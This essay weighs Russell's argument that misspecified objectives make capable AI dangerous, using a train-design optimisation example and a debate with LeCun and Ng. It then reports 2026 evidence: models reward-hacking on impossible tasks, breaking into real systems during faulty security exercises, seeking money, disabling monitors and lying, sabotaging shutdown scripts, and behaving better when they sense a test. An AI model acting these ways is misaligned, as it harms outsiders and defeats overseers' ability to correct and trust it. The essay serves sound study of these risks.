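For a small example, suppose a machine designs a train and has ten units of effort to divide among speed (s), comfort (c) and quiet (q):

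s + c + q = 10, with none of them below zero.

If the machine's reward is s, every unit it allocates to comfort or quiet reduces its reward by one unit. The best design is therefore s = 10, c = 0, q = 0. The reward includes no penalty for comfort itself, but it gives the machine no reason to allocate anything to it.

If the first units of each quality matter most to passengers, their satisfaction might be √s + √c + √q. That comes to about 5.5 for an even split and about 3.2 for the machine's design.

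A better machine makes this worse. If a designer picked a split at random, with all splits equally likely, comfort and quiet would together get 6.7 units on average, and speed would get nine or more in only one split in 100. A machine that tries 300 random splits and keeps the fastest has a 95% chance of finding one of those. A strong optimiser therefore removes the comfort that a weak one would leave passengers by luck. This is why Russell thought progress in AI would make a badly chosen objective more dangerous.

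The obvious fixes help little. If engineers require at least two units of comfort, the machine provides exactly two, puts eight into speed and leaves none for quiet. If they reward all three qualities but weight speed at 1.1 and the others at 1, the machine again puts all ten units into speed. The engineers would have to list everything passengers care about and get the trade-offs right.

Russell's word "often" matters because a neglected variable gets worse only if it competes with a rewarded one. If smoother track made the train both faster and quieter, a machine rewarded for speed would also make the train somewhat quieter. The harm also depends on what the machine controls. An uncomfortable train is a nuisance, but the same mistake becomes a catastrophe only if the machine can affect things such as the food supply or the atmosphere.

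Brooks raised a different objection, that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell replied in 2019 that the machine might understand them perfectly well, but that harms missing from its objective would be "none of its concern". The train designer could predict exactly how many passengers would complain, and the prediction would not change its reward. Russell drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver does not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

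That answers Brooks's claim that such a machine was impossible, but it doesn't show how likely engineers are to build one. In a public exchange with Russell on Facebook in 2019, Yann LeCun argued that people smart enough to design a superintelligent machine would not be "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it a foolish objective and no safeguards. Russell thought clever engineers would make the mistake too, because nobody can write down everything people value. He called the whole practice of giving machines a fixed objective "simply bad engineering".

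### Staying switched on

LeCun also said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell argued that a machine would try to preserve itself even if nobody built in that instinct, because staying on helps it with almost any task.

Suppose a machine always finishes its job if it keeps running, but people switch it off early one time in ten. It succeeds 90% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 100% of the time if it can prevent people from using the switch. Preventing them would therefore help it do its job, even if its objective doesn't mention survival. Money and computing power are useful in the same way, because they help with most jobs.

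*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that under most reward functions, the best policy for a machine that learns from rewards is to keep a range of options open. The proof is about machines that act optimally, and real ones do not. A machine with an hour's work and little chance of interruption would also gain almost nothing by resisting interruption. The incentive to resist is strongest for a capable machine with a long task, and companies are trying to build machines of this kind.

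### An unvisited planet or a journey under way

If Russell is right, the danger comes from success at the field's ordinary goal. He wrote in 2014 that people were spending billions a year on improving decision-making, whatever the objective, and that this was the field's mainstream aim, "not the secret plot of some lone evil genius". Ordinary research would then already be moving towards the danger, as in his image of moving humanity to Mars with nothing to breathe. If the danger requires sentience, or an invention that nobody is close to, Ng's image of an unvisited planet fits better, because people could improve speech recognition for decades without getting any nearer to the danger.

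The moonshine story supports Ng's view of ordinary research better than Russell's. The atomic bomb depended on the idea of a chain reaction and the discovery of fission, both separate from the work of the physicists who fired protons at lithium. Improving their machines would not have produced a bomb. Ng told Garling in May 2015 that a computer might turn evil if someone invented a technology then unknown, and atomic weapons were in much the same position in 1933. Russell's argument about omitted variables does not depend on an unforeseen invention.

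Events after 2015 partly supported both views. Researchers needed new ideas, including the transformer, to get from Ng's networks, which matched photographs to captions, to agents. But they were looking for better products and better scores. Models began to pursue objectives that their makers had not intended before anyone had invented a conscious or malicious machine.

### Cheating on tests

Two experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show different ways this can happen. In one, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them that it was right, without making it more accurate. This is Russell's mechanism, since the feedback rewarded approval rather than truth. In the other, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old place. The reward had been correct,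 but the program had learned to go to the location instead of to the coin, so choosing the objective more carefully would not have been enough.

Reward hacking is now common enough to measure. Companies publish a system card with each new model, a long document that describes their tests of it. One of Anthropic's tests sets a model programming problems that have no proper solution, so it can either admit defeat or cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of attempts in which models cheated:

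| Test | Model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded more to instructions, whereas Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks after a warning. These figures overstate how often the models would cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. But they show that a model can work towards a passing mark when it can't do the job the mark is meant to measure, and that telling it not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent this.

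A more capable model can be more dangerous even though it misbehaves less often, because it can do more damage when it does. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, quotes Anthropic calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment.

### Attacks on real systems

More serious cases became public that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests.

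In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

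The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but continued in most re-runs.

In some ways, these incidents closely resemble Russell's account. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercises people had given them. The models gave too little weight to the harm they might do to outsiders, much as the train designer gives none to comfort. At one point Mythos 5 looked for money, though nobody had given it that goal, because it needed to pay for something that would help with its task.

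Anthropic searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case and found no single origin. That kind of reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, which counts against the simplest explanation, that rewards directly reinforced it. The incidents therefore show the behaviour Russell predicted but don't prove that it arose in the way he described.

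The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with the same model, though this time the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The institute had asked the model to carry out an attack, so that result doesn't show how often it would do such things in ordinary use. Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, mostly from tests and training, and found no further incidents as severe as its four. In many of those transcripts, though, the models had no opportunity to attack anything real, so the scan doesn't give an everyday rate either.

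### What contrived tests can't show

Sceptics object that models behave alarmingly in experiments because of the situations researchers put them in. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it, but researchers had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists attempted self-preservation and blackmail among the behaviours seen in controlled experiments "under specific circumstances". A model trained on thousands of stories about rebellious robots may simply be continuing a similar story when it behaves this way.

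Uuk and colleagues examined this objection by reviewing 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Three of them scored each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. None of the 19 did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The team rated the evidence for reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards the risk but had serious gaps. The rating is not a probability. They found the evidence on whether models could copy themselves to other computers contradictory and called it speculative.

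The six researchers' caution is persuasive because three of them, including the lead author, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of January 2015. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found the evidence weak. But they don't think this refutes the theoretical argument. They point out that good evidence of the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions may be impossible to get, because nobody could responsibly run the test.

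The faulty security exercises were close to being such a test by accident, since they involved the real internet and caused real damage. A sceptic can still argue that a model told to attack something with its safeguards off reveals little about one that is helping somebody with a spreadsheet. Anthropic agrees that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but admits that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

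Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to elicit one. When the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5.

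Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that the system card doesn't estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how far to trust a good result.

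### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people could lose control of AI altogether only if systems had the abilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and enough access to do serious harm. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That reason is weaker now, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

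There is much less evidence that machines tend to resist correction. Russell expected a capable machine to do this, and a machine that people could not correct would have to. The models in Anthropic's incidents did not coordinate with one another or hide what they had done, and some tried to stop the task. OpenAI's o3 did sabotage a shutdown script in Palisade's tests, but only in a small share of runs and in an artificial setting. Researchers have mostly found models acting recklessly to complete an assigned task, which can cause real damage but still leaves people able to switch the machine off afterwards.

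Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The incidents only partly support the second group. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on these incidents, the monitors designed to block actions as they happened worked reliably, but another kind would have missed the Mythos 5 attack.

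Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a reassuring answer, but Mowshowitz, who disputes another of the company's risk decisions about Mythos 5.2, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from misalignment remains low.

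Ng said he saw no path to software that turns "evil." That is still defensible if evil means malice, since Anthropic found no sign of malice even in its worst case. But he offered it as a reason not to worry about harm, and models have since done harm without malice while working on tasks people gave them. Russell was right that ordinary research could lead to such harm. Whether it also leads to machines nobody can stop depends on his second claim, about self-preservation, for which there is still little evidence.
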